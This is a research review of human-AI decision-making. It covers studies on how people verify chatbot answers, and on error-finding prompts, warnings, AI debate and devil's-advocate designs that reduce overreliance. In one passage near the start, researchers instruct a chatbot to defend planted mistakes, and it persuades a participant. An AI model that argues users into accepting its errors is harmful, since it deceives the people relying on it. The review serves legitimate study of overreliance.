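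In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people. In one task, people ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the Moon or in a desert. Nine people paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Someone coding the transcripts would probably count these as attempts to expose an error, yet this pattern appeared only among people who relied heavily on the chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its mistakes, and one participant reported arguing with it and being convinced.

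*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) classified something close to strategy, the order in which people used AI and checked by hand. It recorded 22 people checking an article about films with AI tools, tables and charts. Nine usually started with the AI and then confirmed its verdict by hand, six did the reverse, and four worked both ways at once. The study didn't relate these orders to accuracy. People judged true claims correctly 42 times out of 45 but misleading ones only 15 times out of 29. Most mistakes came from one claim, that audiences universally prefer serious stories because dramas have the highest average rating. Dramas did have the highest average rating, so a chart of ratings would have seemed to support the claim whether people made it before or after asking the AI.

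Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although GPT-3.5's initial guess had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from several lines of questioning. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. The other 12 included people who already knew the answer or chose it by misclicking. The 40 cases suggest that probing can work, but the researchers didn't analyse the conversations that ended in a wrong answer, where people may have probed just as much.

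### Confounds

A person may believe that the AI is wrong before checking its answer. If Nadia had suspected from the start that the answer was Luna 9, a search for "Luna 9 first soft landing" would have been a negative test of the chatbot's answer and a positive test of her own. Researchers who score every check against the AI's answer would call her a falsifier, even though she was looking for support for her own belief. Researchers need to ask people what they think before they start checking, and again whenever they change their minds.

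A study's instructions can also produce the checking behaviour that researchers count. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), 22 people with data analysis experience reviewed work by an AI. The researchers put a mistake in the practice task to make participants vigilant. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants a list of questioning techniques, such as presenting each possible answer to the model separately. People may check quite differently outside a study.

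The hardest problem is that people may choose how to check an answer because they already suspect an error. In the study of analysts, participants noticed a possible problem 31 times before they had confirmed an error. In 13 of these cases, they switched from following the AI's procedure to examining the data. A correlation between data checks and caught errors would therefore partly reflect earlier suspicion. *Show me the evidence* found that people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The same could be true of Mendel's psychiatrists, since those who doubted the depression diagnosis had more reason to ask about Alzheimer's.

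### A study that would settle it

Random assignment deals with this last problem because it makes the groups equally suspicious at the start, on average. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* randomly gave 156 medical students no prior diagnosis, a correct one or a wrong one before a simulated case, and 92%, 94% and 27% of the groups, respectively, reached the right diagnosis. The study randomized whether the hypothesis was right, but it would also have needed to randomize how the students tested it.

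A full study of AI answers could go like this:

1. Collect 20 AI answers that experts have judged, ten right and ten wrong, and tell all participants that half are wrong.
2. Ask each person how likely each answer is to be right before assigning them a strategy.
3. Randomly ask one group to find the best evidence for each answer, and another to work out what would be true if it were wrong and look for that. Let a third group check however they like.
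4. Give everyone the same time per answer, and don't let them move on early.
5. Have people write down what they expect before each check. Coders who know neither the group nor the right answers then score the checks, to see whether people did as the researchers asked.
6. Count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately, and record how sure people are at the end.

The analysis should compare the groups as assigned, even if some people didn't follow their instructions. Someone in the confirming group who switched to looking for errors may have done so because an answer looked suspicious, and counting that person in the other group would bring the confound back.

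A study with about 75 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong answers people accept, if each person's judgements are only weakly correlated (0.1).

Telling people to consider how an answer could be wrong may make them distrustful. A second version could avoid this by giving everyone neutral instructions and having the researchers choose the searches, with one group getting searches that support the answer and the other getting searches that could refute it. If the group with potentially refuting searches accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the checks themselves would explain the improvement. If people accepted fewer wrong answers only in the first version, and also rejected more right ones, the instruction would probably have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers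 from wrong ones.

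## Asking people to look for errors

Ruth never asked where the Surveyor answer would fail. One remedy is to tell people to ask, but this instruction made no significant difference in Mynatt and colleagues' simulated laboratory in 1977, and later attempts gave mixed results. Much depended on whether the instruction told people what to look for and whether they could find it.

### Disconfirming in the number game

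Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who introduced the DAX and MED version of Wason's game in 1980, had first tried three simpler ideas:

- They told people to try to disconfirm their guesses. People did so readily, but they were no more efficient at finding the rule.
- They let people form a strong hypothesis from confirming cases, and only then raised the possibility of disconfirming it. This didn't help either.
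- They taught people to consider several hypotheses at every step. These people did worse.

Telling people to disconfirm a guess doesn't tell them how to choose the test, which is the hard part. Suppose a player thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two". She could follow the instruction by proposing either 6-4-2 or 1-7-23, since both clash with her guess. The answer to 6-4-2 is "no", as she expected, so her guess survives. The answer to 1-7-23 is "yes", which refutes it.

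Four years later, the same kind of instruction worked. Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, told some people to confirm their guesses and others to disconfirm them, and suggested no strategy to the rest. The people who tried to disconfirm found the rule significantly more often, and they looked for and obtained more evidence against their guesses. Gorman, Gorman and colleagues (1984), in *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, got the same result with groups working on a different task and with individuals playing the number game.

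Gorman and Gorman trace the conflict with earlier studies to feedback. In the usual game, a player who announces a wrong rule is told it's wrong, even without running a negative test. Gorman and Gorman told people nothing about their guesses until the end, so players who never looked for a mistake would never hear of one, and the instruction to look could help more. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving feedback to some people and not to others. If it's right, the instruction may also help people check a chatbot's answers, because they don't get that feedback either.

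The instruction failed again when the rule was harder. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, used the rule "three different numbers". People told to disconfirm proposed more triples that clashed with their guesses, but couldn't get the evidence they needed. Only triples with a repeated number break this rule, and they make up about 3% of triples drawn at random from 1 to 100. A player whose guess has widened to "any three numbers" can't propose a clashing triple, because her guess excludes nothing. To find her error, she would have to try something like 5-5-8, which is a positive test because it fits her guess.

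*Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, a 1989 dissertation, used a card game with hidden rules and gave some players a partner who was told to disprove their hypotheses. In both experiments, players with such a partner found more than twice as many rules as players without one. Telling players to try to disprove their own hypotheses raised the number of rules found in one experiment but not significantly in the other. The partners seem to have helped by playing more informative cards, and perhaps by making players less sure of themselves.

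### Giving people a contrast

Looking for two rules has helped people more reliably than trying to disconfirm one. *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005) puts the usual success rate at about 20% with one rule and over 60% with two. Researchers disagree about why. Having two goals might make people run more tests or more varied ones, or positive tests of the MED rule might expose mistakes about the DAX rule.

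Gale and Ball suspected that people mainly need an example that differs from 2-4-6 in the right way. They gave 43 students the two-rule game and allowed each exactly ten triples and one guess. They told some students at the start that 6-4-2 was a MED triple and told others that 4-4-4 was. Of those who saw 6-4-2, 74% found the DAX rule, compared with 20% of those who saw 4-4-4. Students who saw 4-4-4 still had two rules to look for, but did no better than people usually do when looking for one. Nobody solved the problem without proposing at least one decreasing triple.

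This comparison isn't quite fair, since 6-4-2 is 2-4-6 reversed and nearly gives the answer away. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, later found that a second rule helped whether the labels were DAX and MED or "fits" and "does not fit", so the effect doesn't depend on giving the second rule its own name.

People can learn to produce the contrast themselves. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) randomly assigned 180 people to three groups of 60. One group learned to list the properties of 2-4-6, write down the opposite of each, and propose triples with the opposite property. A second group learned to list the properties and propose triples that had them. The third had no training. Everyone had three chances to announce the rule.

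| Training | Found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| List properties, then test their opposites | 78% |
| List properties, then test those | 38% |
| None | 37% |

Listing the properties had no effect on its own. People who tested opposites proposed fewer triples before each guess than the untrained group, but they repeated themselves less and tried a decreasing triple sooner. Jhaveri and colleagues instructed language models to think in opposites, which works in much the same way.

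Ruth could check the chatbot's reply by thinking in opposites. Surveyor 1 was American, so she could look for soft landings by other countries' craft, and would find Luna 9. But Surveyor 1 was also uncrewed, and looking for crewed landings would lead her to Apollo 11, which doesn't help because it landed three years later. She would have several checks to try, but wouldn't know in advance which of them would expose the error.

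### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a related instruction outside the number game in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They had people with firm views on capital punishment evaluate research on it. People tend to find fault with studies that contradict their views and to overlook the same faults in studies that agree. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more than the request to be fair did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result.

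Asking people to be objective probably failed because biased people already think they are being fair, so the request doesn't tell them what to do differently. They can act on a more specific question, such as "What would you think of this method if it had found the reverse?"

Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the idea to anchors. Car experts estimated the value of a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. The price pulled their estimates less if they had first given arguments against it. Mussweiler and colleagues took this as support for the selective accessibility model, since the arguments would bring to mind facts that don't fit the anchor. Other researchers have since cast doubt on that model, but the instruction could work even if the model is wrong, because an expert who has just explained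 why a price is too high has a reason to give a lower estimate, however the price first affected her.

Arguments against an answer also affect confidence. *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) reports experiments in which people answered two-option general-knowledge questions and estimated the probability that they were right. In one experiment, people who first wrote reasons for and against both options made more accurate estimates. In another, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Only the reason against it improved their estimates. People seem to think of supporting reasons unprompted, so asking for another adds little.

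Mussweiler and colleagues' anchors were always wrong, so any move away from them was an improvement. An AI's answer is often right, and people asked to explain why it's wrong can usually think of a reason anyway. Asking them to do this is useful only if they find better reasons when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

### Questioning an AI's plan

The fullest test of such prompts on AI output comes from Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who studied how people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A plan lists the steps the AI proposes to take, so that the user can see whether it has understood the request. The 214 participants, from the UK and the US, each reviewed five tasks:

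1. a short library notice, as a warm-up
2. an analysis of product reviews, with one wrong step planted in the plan
3. a persuasive essay
4. a rewrite of council meeting minutes, with an essential step missing
5. a news summary, with irrelevant steps added

GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, and any error in a plan carried over into its draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt, rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback. Good feedback could earn them a bonus. The researchers then compared the feedback with the list of planted errors.

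Each person got one of four versions:

- **Assumptions.** People picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in order to include it. They could choose from suggestions that GPT-4o had written or write their own.
- **What if.** People picked the step they thought most critical, and then worked out what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both.** The assumptions prompt came first and the what-if prompt second.
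- **None.** People clicked a button to go on.

People with the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback, followed by those with both prompts, those with neither, and those with the what-if prompt. People with the assumptions prompt also accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people with the what-if prompt accepted the most. The differences between these two groups were small but statistically significant. No other difference in accuracy or overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions prompt and no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but these comparisons show only that it did better than the what-if prompt.

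Their own statistical model, which also takes account of the task and of differences between people, seems to contradict even that. It gives accuracy in the opposite order:

| Prompt | People | Accuracy in the model | Accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

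The most likely explanation is that the researchers entered the data for the model backwards, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct judgement. Swapping the two values back restores the order in the raw results. The effects of the tasks are also reversed. People were less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors in the raw results, but the model shows them as more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues describe the model as consistent with the raw results, although they report elsewhere that the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy.

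If the coding is backwards, the model's results support the assumptions prompt more strongly than the raw comparisons did. The odds of accurate feedback would be about 2.2 times as high with the prompt as without one. That difference is significant in one of the paper's tests, but not in another that corrects for multiple comparisons. If the coding is correct, the prompt made accurate feedback less likely. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to be sure.

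Ghosh and colleagues think asking about assumptions may work better than asking "what if?" because it takes less effort, since an assumption is already there in the step but the consequences of a change have to be imagined. It may also help that a person can check whether an assumption is false by looking at the source document. The answer to "What would happen if this step failed?" shows how much the step matters, but not whether there is anything wrong with it.

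Both prompts start from the steps in the plan and neither asks what is missing, so they are poorly suited to a plan that leaves out a step, like the one for the council minutes. Checking the four missions in "Apollo 11, 12, 14 and 15" has the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues didn't design the study to compare types of error, so it can't show whether the missing step was harder to catch.

A separate group of 12 people thought aloud while working with the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Both prompts often sent them back to the source document, even if they had barely looked at it before. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, and the assumptions prompt led them to a step where the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that wasn't in the document.

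In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people decisions about how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, and tested three forcing functions. People had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. They changed when people saw the answer, and nobody had to look for a mistake in it. The study is therefore a precedent for the experiments in which Kokje and colleagues had people judge faces first or ask for the AI's verdict, but it provides little evidence about prompts to find errors. Ghosh and colleagues, who present their work as following this study, incorrectly say that it required people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong.

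### A general warning

The simplest intervention is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue from imaginary patients as diseased or healthy by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI helped with the first 60 images, and its errors were all of the same kind. People then classified 25 more images alone. In the first experiment, with 175 people, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when working alone.

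In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In a third, with 243 people, those who had the AI's help and the warning still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

The task also gave a warning a good chance of working, because anyone suspicious enough to look could see on the screen which cells were more common. Ruth didn't have the evidence in front of her. If the chatbot had warned her that it can make mistakes, she might have checked a fifth detail about Surveyor 1 and found that it matched too.

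Warnings have done less well on harder tasks. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, recruited 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three altered versions. One added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted the words the model was least certain of. In the third, called an implicit answer, GPT-4o gave its reasoning without its conclusion.

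For the logic questions, Bo and colleagues looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, and counted how often people followed the advice when it was right and how often they didn't when it was wrong. The last two columns of the table show how many good decisions people would make at these rates if the AI were right in 50% or 80% of such disagreements.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Good decisions, AI right in 50% | Good decisions, AI right in 80% |
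| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

The highlighting and the implicit answer made people better at resisting wrong advice, but also seem to have made them reject more right advice. The highlighting therefore works better than ordinary advice only if the AI is right in fewer than 56% of the disagreements, and the implicit answer only if it is right in fewer than 70%. These figures are rough because the drops in following right advice could be due to chance.

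The disclaimer did better on both counts, which is surprising because it was the same sentence on every answer. The improvement was barely significant, even without correcting for the number of comparisons. None of the interventions improved overall reliance when people were estimating beans. It's also unclear how the disclaimer worked. It told people to verify the information, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade as people get used to seeing the same message.

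None of these experiments compared a warning with a prompt that directs people to a particular check. A warning changes how suspicious people are of every answer, while a good directed prompt changes which evidence they look at. A directed prompt could therefore help people catch errors without rejecting more right answers. Ghosh and colleagues' study is weak evidence on this. People with the assumptions prompt rejected the fewest faultless drafts, but the differences weren't significant, and only two drafts were faultless, one of them a 45-word library notice.

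A directed prompt can also focus on the wrong thing, as did most of the research questions that GPT-4 wrote about its wrong answers for Recchia and colleagues. Other prompts are only partly effective, such as Leung and Urminsky's request to imagine the opposite search query.

### Effort and annoyance

People who tested opposites in the number game took longer to find the rule than those with no training. In Bo and colleagues' bean task, people given the implicit answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people given the ordinary version. Asking about assumptions added little effort in Ghosh and colleagues' study. Overall mental workload was about the same in all four groups, and people found the assumptions prompt less demanding than the two prompts together.

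When most answers are right, even a short check of each one takes a lot of time per extra error caught. Suppose an AI gets 91 of 100 answers right, and a prompt to look for errors adds one minute per answer and raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%. (The minute and the two shares are invented.) The user spends 100 extra minutes and catches about 1.8 more errors on average, or roughly one for every 55 minutes. That is worth the time for someone checking drug doses, but not for someone settling a bet.

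People also dislike many of these interventions, and how much they like one is a poor guide to whether it works. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either one alone, but were no better at judging the drafts. Bo and colleagues' participants found the advice less helpful with each of the three alterations, including the disclaimer that seemed to improve their decisions on the logic questions. A company that chose features by asking users which they liked could easily drop the ones that help.

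The burden also falls unequally. Buçinca and colleagues found that their forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. One of Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees preferred no prompt and said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Someone who already has a good way of checking may be worse off if they have to use a different one.

Checking takes less work if people question only the claim that matters. For the Surveyor reply, that would mean one search instead of five.

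## Showing people the case against the answer

Even with a prompt to look for errors, the user still has to find them. Ruth could ask herself what the chatbot had assumed and never think of Luna 9. A system could find the opposing evidence and show it to the user, much as Leung and Urminsky's search engine added broader results to people's searches. Like the objections people think of themselves, this evidence is useful only if it is more convincing when the answer is wrong, but a language model can write a fluent case against almost anything.

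### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tried this with the 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5. Each person answered four two-choice questions, chosen so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three. Participants made a first guess, questioned the model (typically for about seven minutes per question, without outside sources) and answered again. Half had first read two arguments written by GPT-4, one for each answer.

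| | Read both arguments | Read neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Growth in people's odds on the model's initial answer | × 2.9 | × 5.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Overall accuracy was 71%, while always accepting the model's initial answer would have given 75%. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they made people less willing to follow the model. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong.

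Recchia and colleagues tested whether the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and found no significant effect. If the arguments had helped, people who read them should have moved towards right answers much more than towards wrong ones, and the difference should have been larger than in the other group. The arguments may just have made people more hesitant about everything.

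The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and the truth. People who did not see the arguments had better Brier scores even though they were slightly less accurate, probably because they deferred more confidently to a model that was right three times out of four.

On the 192 questions where the initial answer was wrong, people overcame it in 72 conversations. On the other 576, where the initial answer was right, people got about 100 wrong. Drawing out contradictions helped in many of the 72 conversations, but Recchia and colleagues doubt it would work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

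Two studies with a similar design were more encouraging. In both, people either read a debate between two AI systems arguing for opposite answers or consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with an adviser. Debate also gave better (lower) Brier scores, 0.231 against 0.335, the reverse of Recchia and colleagues' result.

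The main reason for the difference may be that Rahman and colleagues' adviser was right only about half the time. In their study, people reached the right answer in 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 37% where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have matched the debate. Recchia and colleagues' model was right 75% of the time.

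Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both the debaters and the adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with an adviser. The rise looks large partly because the debate group started below 50%. With two options, people who lost all confidence in their first answer and guessed would also have risen to about 50%.

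### Reasons for doubt when trust is high

Opposing arguments could lead fewer people to abandon right answers if only those who trust the AI too much saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

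Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had GPT-4o write counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons the AI's answer might be wrong without dismissing it. Some people saw them with every answer, some only when their trust was above 8, and some never. Showing them only at high trust reduced overreliance by 10–23% in those moments and raised accuracy by 8–20%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19–36%, so in at least one of the three set-ups people must also have rejected fewer right answers. Perhaps they found weak objections to right answers reassuring.

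Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading them closely.

For people with low trust, the researchers did the opposite and showed reasons supporting the AI's answer. This reduced underreliance by 13–31%. They also combined the two methods in a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people per group:

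| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The model wrote the counter-explanations in this test. It answered each question ten times, and if any attempt reached the other answer, a person with high trust saw the reasoning from one such attempt. A model that has thoroughly learned a mistake would repeat it all ten times, so there would be no counter-explanation to show.

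The opposing reasons may not explain the whole drop in overreliance. In a separate experiment, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced it, although the wait gave them no new information. The method would also be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot, because people in these experiments learned the correct answer after every problem and reported their trust each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, they couldn't reliably identify when it was very high or low.

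### Evidence for and against each option

In all of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI still recommended an answer. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation, an idea he called evaluative AI. The usual system gives an answer and explains why it's right, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) labels "recommend and defend". An evaluative system lists several plausible answers with the evidence for and against each, and the person decides. For a photograph of a skin lesion, it might rule out unlikely conditions and show the evidence on melanoma and two alternatives.

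For the question about the Moon, it might show this:

| Candidate | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyor 1 | A NASA page lists the first soft landing among its achievements | It landed on 2 June 1966, four months after Luna 9 |
| Luna 9 | NASA's page on Luna 9 and ESA both credit it with the first soft landing | It ejected a capsule that rolled upright, so its landing may not count as a true soft landing |

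Ruth would see the deciding date without having to think of Luna 9. But a system with no information about Luna 9 might list only Surveyor 1 and Apollo 11, and the evidence would then favour Surveyor 1. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests drawing the arguments from several models with different sources and styles of reasoning, which might make such gaps less common.

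Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested Miller's idea on 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network. For each post, they had to pick the law it broke. One group had no AI help. For a second group, the AI suggested one law and gave a short reason, and for a third, it gave arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help saw one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong.

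| Share who picked the right law | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is one of the largest in this field. The 4.7-point loss when it was right could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues also couldn't show that the two designs were equally good in that case. The arguments helped most when the AI mistakenly cited a plausible law close to the right one, and less when it cited an irrelevant law, a mistake that did less damage anyway. People also took longer with the arguments. When the AI was right, the median time was 236 seconds with them and 204 without.

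It isn't clear that the opposing evidence produced the gain. When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong law the stronger supporting arguments and often gave the other laws only weak or placeholder ones. People resisted the mistake even though the display favoured it. They may have done better simply because nothing told them which law to pick.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people got a recommendation, with or without extras such as an explanation, and others explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who had no recommendation took 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who had only a recommendation.

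What differed was how much evidence people needed before they said "yes". Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of present themes that a person reported, F is the share of absent themes that they reported by mistake, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "no". Recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, while exploring the evidence without a recommendation left c close to its level for people without AI.

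The recommendations moved people slightly towards neutral, a shift Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias". Without AI, people were very reluctant to say "yes" (c was about 1.16). A lower threshold is worse only if false alarms do more harm than misses, as they would for the forensic analysts Benk and Miller use as an example.

Neither experiment involved checking a factual answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites one that did. In that experiment, people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

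### AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever view someone holds, even a correct one. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an AI devil's advocate for sorting news stories into business, entertainment and politics. After a person chose a category, the AI highlighted words that counted against it and suggested another category to consider, even if the AI agreed with the person. Other participants got an ordinary recommendation or a display of evidence for and against each category, similar to Miller's. Each of the 140 participants used an AI that was right on either 90% or 65% of the stories.

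When an AI played devil's advocate instead of making recommendations, people accepted fewer of the weaker AI's mistakes but rejected more of the stronger AI's correct judgements. Because this devil's advocate objected to every choice, its objections were no evidence that a choice was wrong. Only the highlighted words could help, and people had to judge those for themselves.

An AI that criticized more selectively had the same effect. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 402 people to predict whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. In one group, people first said which features had led to their prediction, and the AI looked for weak points in that reasoning. Someone who predicted a high price because of the living area and condition might have to say how the number of bedrooms changed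 their confidence. The AI then explained how it would change its own confidence and showed evidence from past sales.

| | Plain recommendation | Critique of the person's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Failed to follow it when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |

The AI was right 80% of the time. Out of 100 predictions, the critique would therefore stop people from following about 2.5 wrong ones and about 6.3 right ones. People who saw the critique were no more accurate than people who saw a recommendation, and they reported more mental effort. Of the 102 who compared the two, 75 preferred a plain recommendation. One said that the critique "made me doubt my answers more".

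In a group, an AI devil's advocate may also support people who disagree with the majority. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of group decisions, a junior member who disagreed with the others felt less alone when an AI also objected. But the junior members described the AI's effect on the decisions as subtle, and one doubted that it was worth the energy.

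Counterarguments can also change people's minds when there is no error to find. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model's counterarguments led some people to reverse their judgement on moral dilemmas with no correct answer. People who were less confident or found the dilemma harder were more likely to do so. A user who abandons an answer after reading the case against it may therefore have responded to the quality of the writing or to their own uncertainty.

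### When the trade pays

These designs tend to make people accept fewer wrong answers, but several also make people doubt more of the right ones. As with the altered advice that Bo and colleagues tested, whether they help overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people who see only an AI's answer accept 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, while people who also see the case against it accept 85% and 40%. The table applies these invented rates to 400 answers and counts accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one as a correct decision.

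| AI's accuracy | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected | Correct decisions, answer only | Correct decisions, with the case against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 276 | 300 |
| 75% | 30 | 30 | 315 | 315 |
| 90% | 12 | 36 | 354 | 330 |

People react in the same way in every row, but the design helps at 60% accuracy and does harm at 90%. If g is the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted and l is the rise in the share of right answers rejected, the break-even accuracy is

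g / (g + l)

The break-even accuracy in the invented example is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. For Tian and colleagues' critic it is 62%, well below their AI's 80% accuracy. For the arguments in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment it is 86%, but this figure depends heavily on a small loss that may have been due to chance. If the true loss were ten points, the break-even accuracy would be 74%.

Ma and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, and their results fit this pattern. With the AI that was right 90% of the time, people made the best decisions with plain recommendations. With the 65% AI, they tended to do best with the evidence for and against each category, but only the difference from the devil's advocate was significant. The researchers told people the AI's accuracy, so people could also adjust how much they trusted it. The break-even formula leaves this out because it assumes that people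 respond the same way however accurate the AI is.

The formula also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does C times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy becomes

gC / (gC + l)

With C = 10, it rises from 62% to 94% for Tian and colleagues' critic. Their AI was 80% accurate, so the critic would then be worth the right answers it led people to reject, even though it didn't make people more accurate.
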